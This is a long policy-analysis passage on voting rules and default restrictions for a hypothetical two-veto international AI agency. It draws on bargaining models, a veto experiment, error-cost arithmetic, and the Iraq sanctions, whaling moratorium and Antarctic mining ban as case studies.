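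Suppose State A and State B could adopt a clumsy ban that also stops many harmless training runs. Each year, this ban is worth 1.5 less to State A than the original ban, and 0.5 less to State B. In a dangerous year, it is still worth 1.5 to State A and 0.5 to State B. In a calm year, it is worth −0.5 to State A and −3.5 to State B.

As in the first example, there is no ban at the start and this year is dangerous. State B will make the proposal next year.

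If the states adopt the clumsy ban now and next year is dangerous, State B will propose replacing it with the better one, and State A will accept. If next year is calm, State B will propose repeal, and State A will accept because the clumsy ban hurts both states in a calm year. State B can therefore expect a total of 1, compared with 0.5 under no ban, and State A can expect 3, compared with 1.5. Both would do better still under a well-designed ban with a sunset clause.

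If State A had the right to propose next year, it could respond to a calm year by proposing the better ban instead of repeal. State B would accept, since it loses 3 under that ban and 3.5 under the clumsy one. Knowing this, State B would refuse the clumsy ban at the start.

In the full model, which has no final year, players use clumsy rules mainly when their preferences are moderately far apart. Players with close preferences can expect to agree on repealing a good rule, while those with very different preferences will disagree about repealing even a clumsy one. Clumsy rules are also more attractive when conditions change quickly, because players can expect to need them only briefly.

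Austen-Smith and colleagues use US climate policy as an example. Republicans blocked a market-based policy under President Obama, whose administration then regulated power plants directly in 2015. Some Republicans may have expected direct regulation to be easier to undo than a carbon tax, which the conservative commentator Jim Manzi had called "a one-way door". A later Republican administration tried to repeal the regulations. But many Republicans also oppose new taxes in general, which would also explain why they blocked the market-based policy.

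A rule that applied only when conditions are dangerous could avoid the whole problem. In the two-year example, it would give the states the same payoffs as a sunset clause. Austen-Smith and colleagues point out that such agreements need someone neutral to establish what the conditions are. Two rival states would have to agree on who decides whether a year is dangerous, and each would have a reason to dispute the decision.

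Austen-Smith and colleagues report an example in which players sometimes choose a clumsy rule even when they could use a sunset clause without any added burden. In practice, sunset clauses do create work, because legislators must vote again on a fixed date even if nothing has changed.

### A veto holder in the laboratory

Researchers have tested bargaining with inherited defaults in experiments on dividing money. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021), a committee of three divides a fixed sum in every round. One member has a veto, so a proposal needs that member's vote and at least one other to pass. Each member is equally likely to make the proposal. If it fails, the committee repeats the previous round's division.

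Suppose three members share 60 units. The veto holder has 30, a second member has 30, and the third has nothing. When the veto holder proposes a new division, it can take the second member's share and give part of it to the third in return for a vote.

The third member won't give this vote in return for almost nothing, because the more the veto holder has, the less the third member can gain when it makes a proposal itself. If there is always a three-in-four chance of another round, it asks for 15 units, leaving the veto holder with 45. If the chance is one in two, it asks for only 7.5, leaving the veto holder with 52.5. The second member now has nothing, so the veto holder can get its vote in the same way next time.

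When another member proposes, the veto holder refuses any cut to its share, so in this equilibrium its share only goes up, and over time it gets almost everything. When members are patient, its share stops growing earlier in some other equilibria. If the veto holder can never make proposals, its share stays where it started.

Nunnari tested these predictions with 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. Each of the eight sessions had twelve students, who worked in committees of three and divided 60 units, worth $2, in each round. A computer chose the starting division at random. After every round, a game had a three-in-four chance of continuing in four of the sessions and a one-in-two chance in the other four. The higher chance gave players more reason to think ahead. The first four sessions produced 160 committees and the other four produced 320.

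| Result | Three-in-four chance of another round | One-in-two chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the veto holder got at least 40 units | 36% | 43% |
| Chance that such a division was followed by another of the same kind | 98% | 97% |
| Rounds in which every member got at least 15 units | 23% | 15% |
| Chance that such a division was followed by another of the same kind | 80% | 55% |

As the theory predicts, the veto holder's average share rose from round to round, and it rose more slowly when games were likely to last longer. Once the veto holder had two-thirds of the money, it almost always kept that much.

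The theory predicts that committees will abandon the roughly equal divisions at once, but these divisions often survived, especially in the longer games. Fairness may explain some of this, although players generally voted for proposals that gave them more.

*Veto power in committees* (2010), an earlier experiment with committees that made only one decision, found that those with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto holders.

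### From dividing money to safety rules

Nunnari's experiment is good evidence that a veto can become more valuable when each decision sets the next default. It also shows that people respond to the chance of future rounds. Something similar might happen when an AI agency divides computing quotas or access to a shared laboratory, where one state's gain is another's loss.

Safety rules differ from the decisions in the experiment because a dangerous training run could harm every member. The experiment's players can only redistribute a fixed sum, so no decision benefits them all. Nunnari describes purely conflicting preferences as a starting point and suggests studying decisions in which members share some interests.

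The players' preferences also never change, since they always want more money. Nobody accepts a division because of an emergency and then wants to reverse it afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't test the reason for refusing a ban in the two-year example, or whether a sunset clause would overcome it. A closer test would let players vote on a rule whose value to them changes between rounds, with and without an expiry date.

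The committees also had only one member with a veto, who gained by playing the other two against each other. If the United States and China both had vetoes, neither could take anything from the other without its consent, although together they might take things from smaller states without theirs. Governments also have to answer to generals, companies and voters, unlike students playing for a few dollars.

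The yearly meetings on Antarctica, where each country with decision-making rights can block a measure, provide evidence from real states. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) compared 366 proposals submitted there since 1991. At the first attempt, countries adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements but only 38% of proposals for new ones. The gap was 28 percentage points after adjustment for the period, the type of site and the route each proposal took.

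Reluctance to create new defaults could explain part of this gap. But new proposals may also be more ambitious, and many of the revisions were routine reviews that the rules required. Most of the gap also came from new arrangements taking longer to pass. Among proposals that sought a formal measure and whose outcome is known, 97% of revisions and 83% of new arrangements passed within two meetings.

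One government can treat the two kinds of proposal differently, as China did with emperor penguins. In 2025, it co-sponsored a revised management plan for a single colony, and the meeting adopted it. China continued to oppose special protection for the whole species, which would have been a new commitment.

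## Comparing the cost of wrong permissions and wrong prohibitions

A wrong permission lets a dangerous training run go ahead, and a wrong prohibition blocks a safe one. Which default leads to better decisions depends on how often states misjudge a run and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Voting models can predict which rules will survive, but they cannot show which default is better because they take each state's preferences as given.

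### Two reviewers who make mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes err. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of two reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy, it needs only one approval, so a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other. They had bureaucracies and markets in mind, since an idea that a central bureau rejects stays unused, while an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another.

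If each reviewer approves a project with probability *a*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *a*² and the polyarchy with probability *a*(2 − *a*), which is higher. The polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones.

An AI agency in which two states hold vetoes works like a hierarchy under a restrictive default, because a run needs approval from both states. Under a permissive default it works like a polyarchy, because the agency stops a run only if both states vote to forbid it.

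Suppose each state misjudges 20% of runs, whether they are safe or dangerous, and the two states' mistakes are independent. Under a restrictive default, a dangerous run goes ahead only if both states are wrong, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A safe run goes ahead only if both are right, which happens 64% of the time, so the agency blocks 36% of safe runs. A permissive default reverses these figures. If 5% of runs are dangerous, the results for 1,000 runs are:

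| | Restrictive default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs permitted, out of 50 | 2 | 18 |
| Safe runs blocked, out of 950 | 342 | 38 |

The restrictive default prevents 16 wrong permissions at the price of 304 more wrong prohibitions, or 19 for each one. It is the better default if a wrong permission costs more than 19 times as much as a wrong prohibition. In general, if *p* is the probability that a run is dangerous, the restrictive default is better when

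loss from a wrong permission ÷ loss from a wrong prohibition > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

This break-even ratio is 99 when 1% of runs are dangerous and 4 when 20% are. An agency could reasonably use a permissive default for small runs, which are rarely dangerous, and a restrictive default for the largest. A restrictive default also suits emergency halts, since stopping a safe run for a week does little harm.

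The 20% error rate does not appear in the formula. The default matters only when the states disagree, and here they disagree on 32% of safe runs and 32% of dangerous ones, so a disagreement does not make a run more or less likely to be dangerous.

The break-even ratio changes if states make one kind of mistake more often. If each state rejects 30% of safe runs but approves only 5% of dangerous ones, most of their disagreements concern safe runs, and the ratio rises from 19 to 84. If each approves 30% of dangerous runs and rejects only 5% of safe ones, the ratio falls to about 4, so a restrictive default is more necessary when reviewers are careless than when they are cautious.

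Adding veto holders makes either default harder to overturn. If five states hold vetoes and each independently errs 20% of the time, a restrictive default blocks 67% of safe runs and a permissive one allows 67% of dangerous runs. A majority vote among three such states would misjudge about 10% of each. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how much agreement a committee should require, given the cost of each kind of error.

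### The most optimistic state and the most pessimistic one

Under a permissive default, a run goes ahead if the most optimistic state favors it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine this problem for actors who all want the common good. Each actor can take a step alone and estimates the step's value with a random error. The more actors there are, the more likely one is to badly overestimate the value and take a harmful step.

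If the step does one unit of harm and the errors in judging it have a standard deviation of one unit, a single actor takes it by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 29% with two actors and about 50% with four. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but it took only one of them, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859.

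A restrictive default has the opposite problem, because it lets the most pessimistic state decide. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. The curse alone therefore doesn't favor either default. It counts against a permissive default when the harm from a wrong permission is larger than the benefit lost to a wrong prohibition, or harder to undo.

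A state can correct for the curse by remembering that its vote matters only when the other state disagrees. In one version of the model, harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, and each of two actors should act alone only if its estimate of a step's value is above 0.54 rather than zero. By symmetry, a veto holder under a restrictive default should block a run only if its estimate is below −0.54.

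Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers choose how strict to be, which can reverse the earlier comparison. For example, a safety test might have a lenient setting that passes every safe run and half the dangerous ones, and a strict setting that fails every dangerous run and half the safe ones. If both states use the lenient setting under a restrictive default, the agency permits every safe run and a quarter of the dangerous ones. If both use the strict setting under a permissive default, the agency blocks every dangerous run and a quarter of the safe ones. In this case, the permissive default is better when wrong permissions are very harmful.

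This reversal requires a test that can catch every dangerous run, and nobody has one. It also requires both states to be strict with their own companies, since one lax state is enough to let a run through. But it suggests that two states that check each other's work could each be more lenient, which would allow some of the 36% of safe runs that a restrictive default blocks.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case for restraint. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action rare enough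 to be useful. For AI, a record of mostly successes would not settle the question, because a single failure could do far more harm than 19 successes do good.

### Shared mistakes and self-interested votes

Two states that rely on the same safety evaluations will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the states share one judgment in half of all cases, and that judgment is wrong 20% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently. A restrictive default then permits 12% of dangerous runs, compared with 4% if the states always judged independently, and blocks 28% of safe ones, compared with 36%. The break-even ratio is still 19, but the choice of default matters half as much. A shared scientific panel may help states agree on a rule, as in the bargaining model, but it also makes the second state's review less useful as a check.

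The ratio doubles to 38 if some dangers are hard for anyone to see, so that the states share mistakes about dangerous runs but not about safe ones. The second review then catches fewer dangerous runs but blocks as many safe ones as before.

States may also vote for their own advantage. Suppose all 1,000 runs belong to companies in State A. The table shows how much worse a wrong permission must be than a wrong prohibition before the restrictive default is better.

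| How the states vote | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 19 |
| State A always approves, State B judges honestly | 4.75 |
| State A judges honestly, State B always refuses | 76 |
| State A always approves, State B always refuses | 19 |

If State A approves everything its companies propose, a permissive default lets all 50 dangerous runs through. Under a restrictive default, State B's honest review stops 40 of them but also blocks 190 safe runs. If State A instead reviews honestly and State B refuses everything to hold back a rival, a restrictive default blocks all 950 safe runs. State A's review would have stopped 40 of the dangerous runs anyway, so State B's refusals prevent only 10 more.

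If both states vote purely for advantage, their votes carry no information, and the agency follows its default in every case, either banning everything or permitting everything.

States might use vetoes more honestly if they shared the gains from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that may veto AI development even when its total benefits exceed its costs, because they cannot buy shares in the leading AI companies and expect to lose from it. If they can buy the shares, and halting development has only a small cost, they do not veto it. By analogy, State B might judge State A's runs more fairly if it had access to the resulting models. Access would not help with military rivalry, where one state's gain is the other's loss.

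### Decisions that nobody can undo

A wrong permission may be permanent. Suppose a company wants to start a run that is worth 10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. A wrong permission loses ten times as much as a wrong prohibition, but at these odds it would have to lose more than 19 times as much for prohibition to be better on average. Starting now is worth 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so permission looks right.

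Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the value of a safe run to 8 but lets the states learn whether the run is dangerous. They will approve it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 7.6 (0.95 × 8), which is 3.1 more than starting now. Economists call this difference a quasi-option value, the value of what one can learn by delaying an irreversible decision. If the states learned nothing in that year, waiting would be worth only 2.6, and they should start at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay has no value unless it can reduce the uncertainty.

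The idea dates from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, these papers established the case for delay in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to allow a single training run. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as the level of a compute cap. Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect also holds for these, except in some special cases.

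Option value can be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, estimates of danger and benefit may likewise matter more than the option value of being able to learn before deciding.

Permitting a run can also remove the power to prohibit later ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, including the spread of chips, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Because governments may not know when they have lost this ability, Barnett recommends acting early to preserve it, with fairly small downsides. This supports a restrictive default for steps that would end later control, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy.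 It is a weaker argument for banning runs that governments could still monitor and stop.

A ban can also slow learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the possibility that stronger models make safety research more productive, and that findings from weaker models lose value as capabilities grow. If half the knowledge survives each unit of progress, only an eighth survives three units. Researchers may then learn less from a pause now than from a later one, although waiting leaves people exposed to the earlier hazards.

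One compromise is to let models grow slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who does not know everything a company knows or wants. The regulator learns both from larger models and from the passage of time. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. But they assume a single regulator. In an agency where two states hold vetoes, every adjustment would need both states' consent unless the founding agreement included the rule for adjusting the cap.

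### The cost of waiting

Lost benefits can be irreversible too. For example, a cure that arrives five years late does not help those who died in the meantime. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues against long delays. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and AI-driven medicine could raise that to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately would raise average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit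 would be 33%.

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even when most outcomes are worse. At a 97% risk, it rises from 40 years to 42, yet everyone dies at once in 97 cases out of 100. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which Bostrom sets aside for later work, and it compares an immediate launch with none at all. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, some delay is often best if the initial risk is high, though usually less than ten years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

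The comparison therefore depends heavily on how long a wrong prohibition lasts. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Suppose a wrong prohibition delays by one year an AI system that would have prevented all those deaths, and a wrong permission kills all 8 billion people alive. The second loss is about 130 times the first, far above the break-even ratio of 19. But if the delay lasts seven years, the ratio falls below 19 and the permissive default is better. Both assumptions are extreme, since blocking one run is unlikely to delay every cure and most dangerous runs would not kill everyone. Still, the calculation shows that a restrictive default is much easier to defend if the agency can correct its mistakes within a few years.

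Delay also has economic costs. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. They would limit the damage by letting people keep using existing AI systems. Exemptions for medical research could reduce the damage further, if the states could agree on which projects qualify.

### Runs elsewhere and companies that gain from a ban

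A prohibition may just move a dangerous training run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt worldwide, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years.

If half the dangerous runs that an agency blocks happen elsewhere anyway, while the safe runs it blocks never happen, the break-even ratio doubles from 19 to 38. This is a reason to bring in other states before relying on a strict cap. It is a weaker reason to prefer a permissive default, because any restriction members adopted under that default would also drive runs abroad.

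Established companies could also use a restrictive default to keep out competitors. If a company in State A trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before a cap of 10²⁴ took effect, its rivals could not match it, and State A would have a reason to veto a higher cap even if it thought larger runs were safe. Under a permissive default, State A could instead protect the company by vetoing any restriction on its next model.

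The advantage might not last. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead in AI under their agreement, so a cap could hurt the leading state more than it helps. An agency could also weaken the incentive by applying the cap to the use of older models or by requiring their owners to give competitors access. A state whose companies owned such models would probably resist both measures.

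### Getting the rule wrong at the start

The founders could easily choose a bad cap. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴ FLOP, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Aguirre (2025), in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe. With two vetoes, either change could fail.

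A permissive default can preserve a mistake just as well as a restrictive one. Defenders of restriction usually reply that states can approve a wrongly blocked run the next year, but cannot reverse the effects of a dangerous one.

That reply assumes that both veto holders will consent once they have the evidence. For the run worth 10, waiting a year was worth 7.6 because the states would approve the run if it proved safe. If State B would veto it regardless, waiting is worth nothing, and starting immediately, which is worth 4.5, is better despite the risk.

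## Restrictions that stayed because lifting them needed agreement

The UN's trade sanctions on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003, although three of the Security Council's five permanent members had wanted to ease them years earlier. A moratorium has stopped most commercial whaling since the 1980s, and a 1991 protocol forbids mining in Antarctica. In all three cases the restriction stays in place by default, but the number of states needed to block a change differs.

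| Restriction | What loosening it requires | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003 | Nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto | Any one of the five permanent members |
| Whaling moratorium, adopted in 1982 | Three-quarters of the votes cast | Any group with more than a quarter of the votes cast |
| Antarctic mining ban, signed in 1991 | Until at least 2048, the consent of all 29 states with decision-making rights | Any one of the 29 |

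### The sanctions on Iraq

The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had been importing roughly 70% of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*), so its government quickly began rationing.

After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council kept its sanctions on Iraq and gave them a new purpose. *Resolution 687* (1991), which passed by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme, under international inspection. The main condition for ending the ban on Iraqi exports was "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" on this list. The arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise.

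The resolution set a different default for each kind of trade. Food could enter Iraq once a government had notified the Council's sanctions committee. Other essential civilian supplies could enter if no member of the committee objected. Iraq could not export oil without the Council's agreement, although the committee could make exceptions to pay for supplies. Iraq could therefore buy food, but it had lost most of the income it needed to do so.

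The sanctions had no end date. The Council promised to review the rules on supplies every sixty days and most of the others regularly, but if the members disagreed after a review, the sanctions continued.

In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron used the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to stop the UN Security Council from ending or changing a measure already in force. This power could keep every UN member bound by an existing obligation, although the UN Charter's sponsors had defended the veto as protection against new ones. Caron thought this damaged the Council's legitimacy, since a measure that many states had supported could last as long as a single permanent member wanted.

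Caron's remedy was for the Council to write a special voting rule into the sanctions resolution, so that a set number of votes would end the sanctions, with no veto. If the number were twelve out of fifteen, for example, no state could end or prolong the sanctions alone. A time limit would also remove the reverse veto, but it would let one permanent member end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. However, every permanent member has to accept Caron's rule at the start, including the one that expects to want the sanctions for longest.

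### Attempts to ease the sanctions

Russia, France and many elected members of the Council tried to lift the sanctions or change them substantially. The United States and the United Kingdom used their political influence and veto power to keep them, according to Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN. Neither country had to veto a resolution ending the sanctions, because nobody put one to a vote. As in Cameron and McCarty's account of veto bargaining, the veto power had an effect without a veto being cast.

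The members could agree on exemptions. From 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods under UN supervision.

In December 1999, the Council attempted a larger change. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the resolution as a compromise between the United States and Britain, which insisted that Iraq finish disarming, and France and Russia, which had called for an end to the economic sanctions. The resolution created a new inspection body because the previous inspectors had left Iraq a year earlier. If the new inspectors reported that Iraq had cooperated fully for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days and could then renew the suspension (United Nations, 1999).

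This arrangement was an expiring permission, so the sanctions would have remained the default. Each suspension would have ended after 120 days unless the Council voted to renew it, so the United States could have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal. The resolution passed with eleven votes in favour and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained.

Iraq rejected the offer and kept inspectors out until late 2002, so no suspension ever began. The terms gave Saddam Hussein little reason to cooperate, because he would have had to admit inspectors in return for relief that a hostile government could end after four months. Better terms might not have persuaded him either. In 1997, the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, had also rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq met its disarmament obligations. A restriction is a poor incentive to comply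 if one rival can prolong it whatever the target does.

### Hardship and smuggling

By 2003, the oil-for-food programme was the only source of food for 60% of Iraqis, according to UN News' *Security Council approves interim arrangements, UN role in Iraq, lifts sanctions*. Money available for health care fell by 90% during the 1990s, according to an Iraqi health ministry analysis cited in *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. The study also attributes Iraq's decline to wars and economic mismanagement. Real income per person had already fallen by 57% between 1980 and 1988, before sanctions began.

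Nobody has established how many people the sanctions killed. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites two estimates. One attributes between 380,000 and 480,000 deaths of young children from 1991 to 1998 to the Gulf War and the sanctions together. The other puts excess deaths at no more than 68,000 from 1991 to 1996.

Dyson and Cetorelli later concluded that the most influential figures were false. Their university, LSE (2017), reported that they found Saddam Hussein's government had invented a near-doubling of child mortality to provoke international condemnation and get the sanctions lifted. They found no evidence that child mortality was unusually high between 1991 and 2003. Iraq had no vote on the Council, so its government tried to influence those who did. A state or company under a restrictive AI rule would have a similar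 motive to exaggerate the harm, so the agency would need its own evidence of how much harm its prohibitions cause.

Smuggling loosened the sanctions without a vote. *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, a statement from the Independent Inquiry Committee led by former US central banker Paul Volcker, estimates that Iraq smuggled oil worth $10.99 billion outside the programme. That was about six times the $1.8 billion the government made by manipulating the programme itself. Thousands of vehicles carried smuggled goods across the borders, but UN inspectors were authorised to check only the oil and goods that the programme covered. More than 2,000 companies took part in bribes and kickbacks within the programme, according to the United Nations.

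The inquiry still credited the programme with reversing a serious food crisis and saving many lives. It blamed both the Council and the UN's staff for the failures, because the Council had kept part of the administration for its own sanctions committee and left nobody in overall control. Because Council members could not agree to end the sanctions, an exemption meant to be temporary lasted seven years and covered more than $100 billion in transactions.

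### How the sanctions ended

The US-led invasion of 2003 reversed the positions. In April, President George W. Bush called for an end to the sanctions so that oil revenue could pay for reconstruction. The United States had always argued for keeping them until then, according to The Independent's *France and Russia prepare for battle over UN sanctions*.

Russia and Germany now wanted UN inspectors to certify that Iraq had no banned weapons before the sanctions were lifted, according to DW's *U.N. Security Council Wrangles Over Sanctions* (2003). The United States had sent its own inspectors and showed little interest in letting the UN's return. France, which had opposed the war, proposed suspending most of the sanctions. Germany had only an elected seat, so it had no veto, but Russia could have used the reverse veto to keep the sanctions on a country that American forces now occupied.

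Russia chose not to use its veto. On 22 May 2003, the UN Security Council voted fourteen to none, with Syria not taking part, to adopt *Resolution 1483*, which ended the prohibitions on trade with Iraq except those on arms. On inspections, the Council stated only that it intended to revisit the inspectors' mandates. Some members had asked for a new vote after a year on the powers that the resolution gave the occupying states. As in 1991, they got a review instead, and the powers would continue until Iraq had a recognised government.

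US-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Part of the justification for the sanctions had therefore been gone for more than a decade when they ended, although Iraq's obstruction had made this hard to verify. The sanctions ended because the United States, which had blocked repeal, overthrew the Iraqi government and no longer wanted them, not because of new evidence about the weapons.

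The voting rule explains why dissatisfied members could not end the sanctions sooner, but not why the United States and Britain wanted to keep them or why Iraq refused the offer of 1999. Iraq suffered most of the harm from the sanctions and had no vote, while the United States and Britain suffered comparatively little. In an AI agency, a state that vetoed a higher compute cap would also be restricting its own companies.

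According to Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, the experience of the Iraq sanctions led three other permanent members, France, Russia and China, to favour time limits. Boon (2014), in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, reports that the United States and Britain objected because they feared that a target would expect relief after doing far less than the Council had demanded. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply.

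Opponents of time limits also worried that every renewal could be vetoed. A Council working group discussed time limits from 2001 to 2003 without reaching agreement, though twelve-month limits became the most common practice. The deadlock fits Dziuda and Loeper's expectation that states may disagree as much about sunset clauses as about the rules themselves.

### The whaling moratorium

A minority of states can block a change to the whaling moratorium, though no single state can veto one. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty, and changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 1982, the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but as with the reviews of the Iraq sanctions, this did not give the moratorium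 an end date.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed to change catch limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits to zero | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006 | Declare that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018 | Allow commercial whaling of abundant species | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The three-quarters rule nearly prevented the moratorium. If two of its 25 supporters had voted against it, the proposal would have failed and whaling would have continued. The same rule has since kept the ban in place, because lifting it also requires a three-quarters majority.

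The 2006 vote is the clearest evidence of that protection. Whaling states and their allies passed, by one vote, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and its majority was sixteen votes short of the number needed to change the catch limits. Under simple majority voting, the same coalition might have reopened commercial whaling.

Japan's 2018 proposal is weaker evidence, although it was a more direct attempt. At a meeting in Brazil, Japan asked the commission to set catch limits for abundant species and to begin changing the treaty so that a simple majority could sometimes set limits. Eighteen of the 68 votes cast would have been enough to block the proposal, and 41 were against it. It would have failed under majority voting too, so the ban survived that year because most voting members supported it.

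A state could avoid the ban without winning a vote, because the treaty exempts any member that objects to a new limit in time, however large the majority behind it. Norway objected, and it hunts minke whales commercially today. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened to reduce its fishing rights in American waters.

Japan kept whaling under another clause, which lets each government issue permits for scientific research. Each state could therefore exempt itself from the restrictive default. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the clause. Japan stopped for a season and returned with a smaller programme.

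Three months after losing the vote in 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the commission. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began hunting commercially the next day, but they caught fewer whales than before. Japan's last research programmes had allowed up to 637 whales a year, 333 of them in the Antarctic. The first commercial quota was 227 for the second half of 2019, and yearly catches have since stayed well below 637. Japan stopped its Antarctic hunt when it left and now hunts only in its own waters.

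Domestic politics explains Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission better than demand for whale meat does. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962 and a few thousand tonnes a year by the time Japan left. Prominent members of the governing party came from regions with whaling ports. Leaving let the government defend coastal whaling while ending an expensive Antarctic hunt that drew constant foreign protests.

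Worldwide catches were also falling before the moratorium. Whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, after many populations had collapsed, the commission's yearly quotas had fallen to about 14,000. Since 1990, whalers have usually killed fewer than 2,000 a year, not counting the hunts the commission permits for indigenous communities.

The moratorium probably caused much of the last fall in catches, but not all of it. The ban does not bind Norway, yet Norwegian whalers caught only 415 minke whales in 2024, little more than a third of their government's own quota of 1,157. Weak demand and a shortage of boats limited the catch.

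The whaling moratorium is still in force in 2026, forty years after it began, and Japan remains outside the International Whaling Commission. Many countries support the ban, so it could survive a change of government in any one of them. The Iraq sanctions no longer had such broad support by 2003. An AI agency that gave vetoes only to the United States and China would be closer to the Iraq case, since a restriction could end as soon as both governments wanted to end it.

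### The Antarctic mining ban

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans all activity relating to mineral resources in Antarctica except scientific research. It replaced a convention that governments had negotiated by 1988, which would have allowed some mining by permit but kept each area closed until all the voting members agreed to open it. The convention could not take effect without the states that claim territory in Antarctica, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused to join. Oil spills that year, including the Exxon Valdez disaster in Alaska, had strengthened public opposition to mining. The refusals blocked the convention and led to the ban.

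People sometimes say that the ban expires in 2048. Article 25 contains no such expiry. Until January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, changing the ban requires the agreement of every state with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty. There are now 29 of them. After that date, any of these states can call a review conference, where the rules are somewhat different:

- To adopt a change, the conference needs a majority of all the protocol's parties, including at least 20 of the 26 states that had decision-making rights in 1991.
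- To bring the change into force, three-quarters of the states with decision-making rights must ratify it, including all 26 of the original group.
- The mining ban continues unless a binding system for regulating Antarctic mining is already in force, with an agreed way to decide which mining is acceptable.

The first threshold makes a proposal easier to pass than it is now, but the second keeps a veto for each of the 26 original states, which include the United States, China and Russia. Under the third condition, the members cannot repeal the ban until they have agreed on what should replace it. An AI agreement could copy this by keeping a cap in force until the members had a working system for approving larger training runs.

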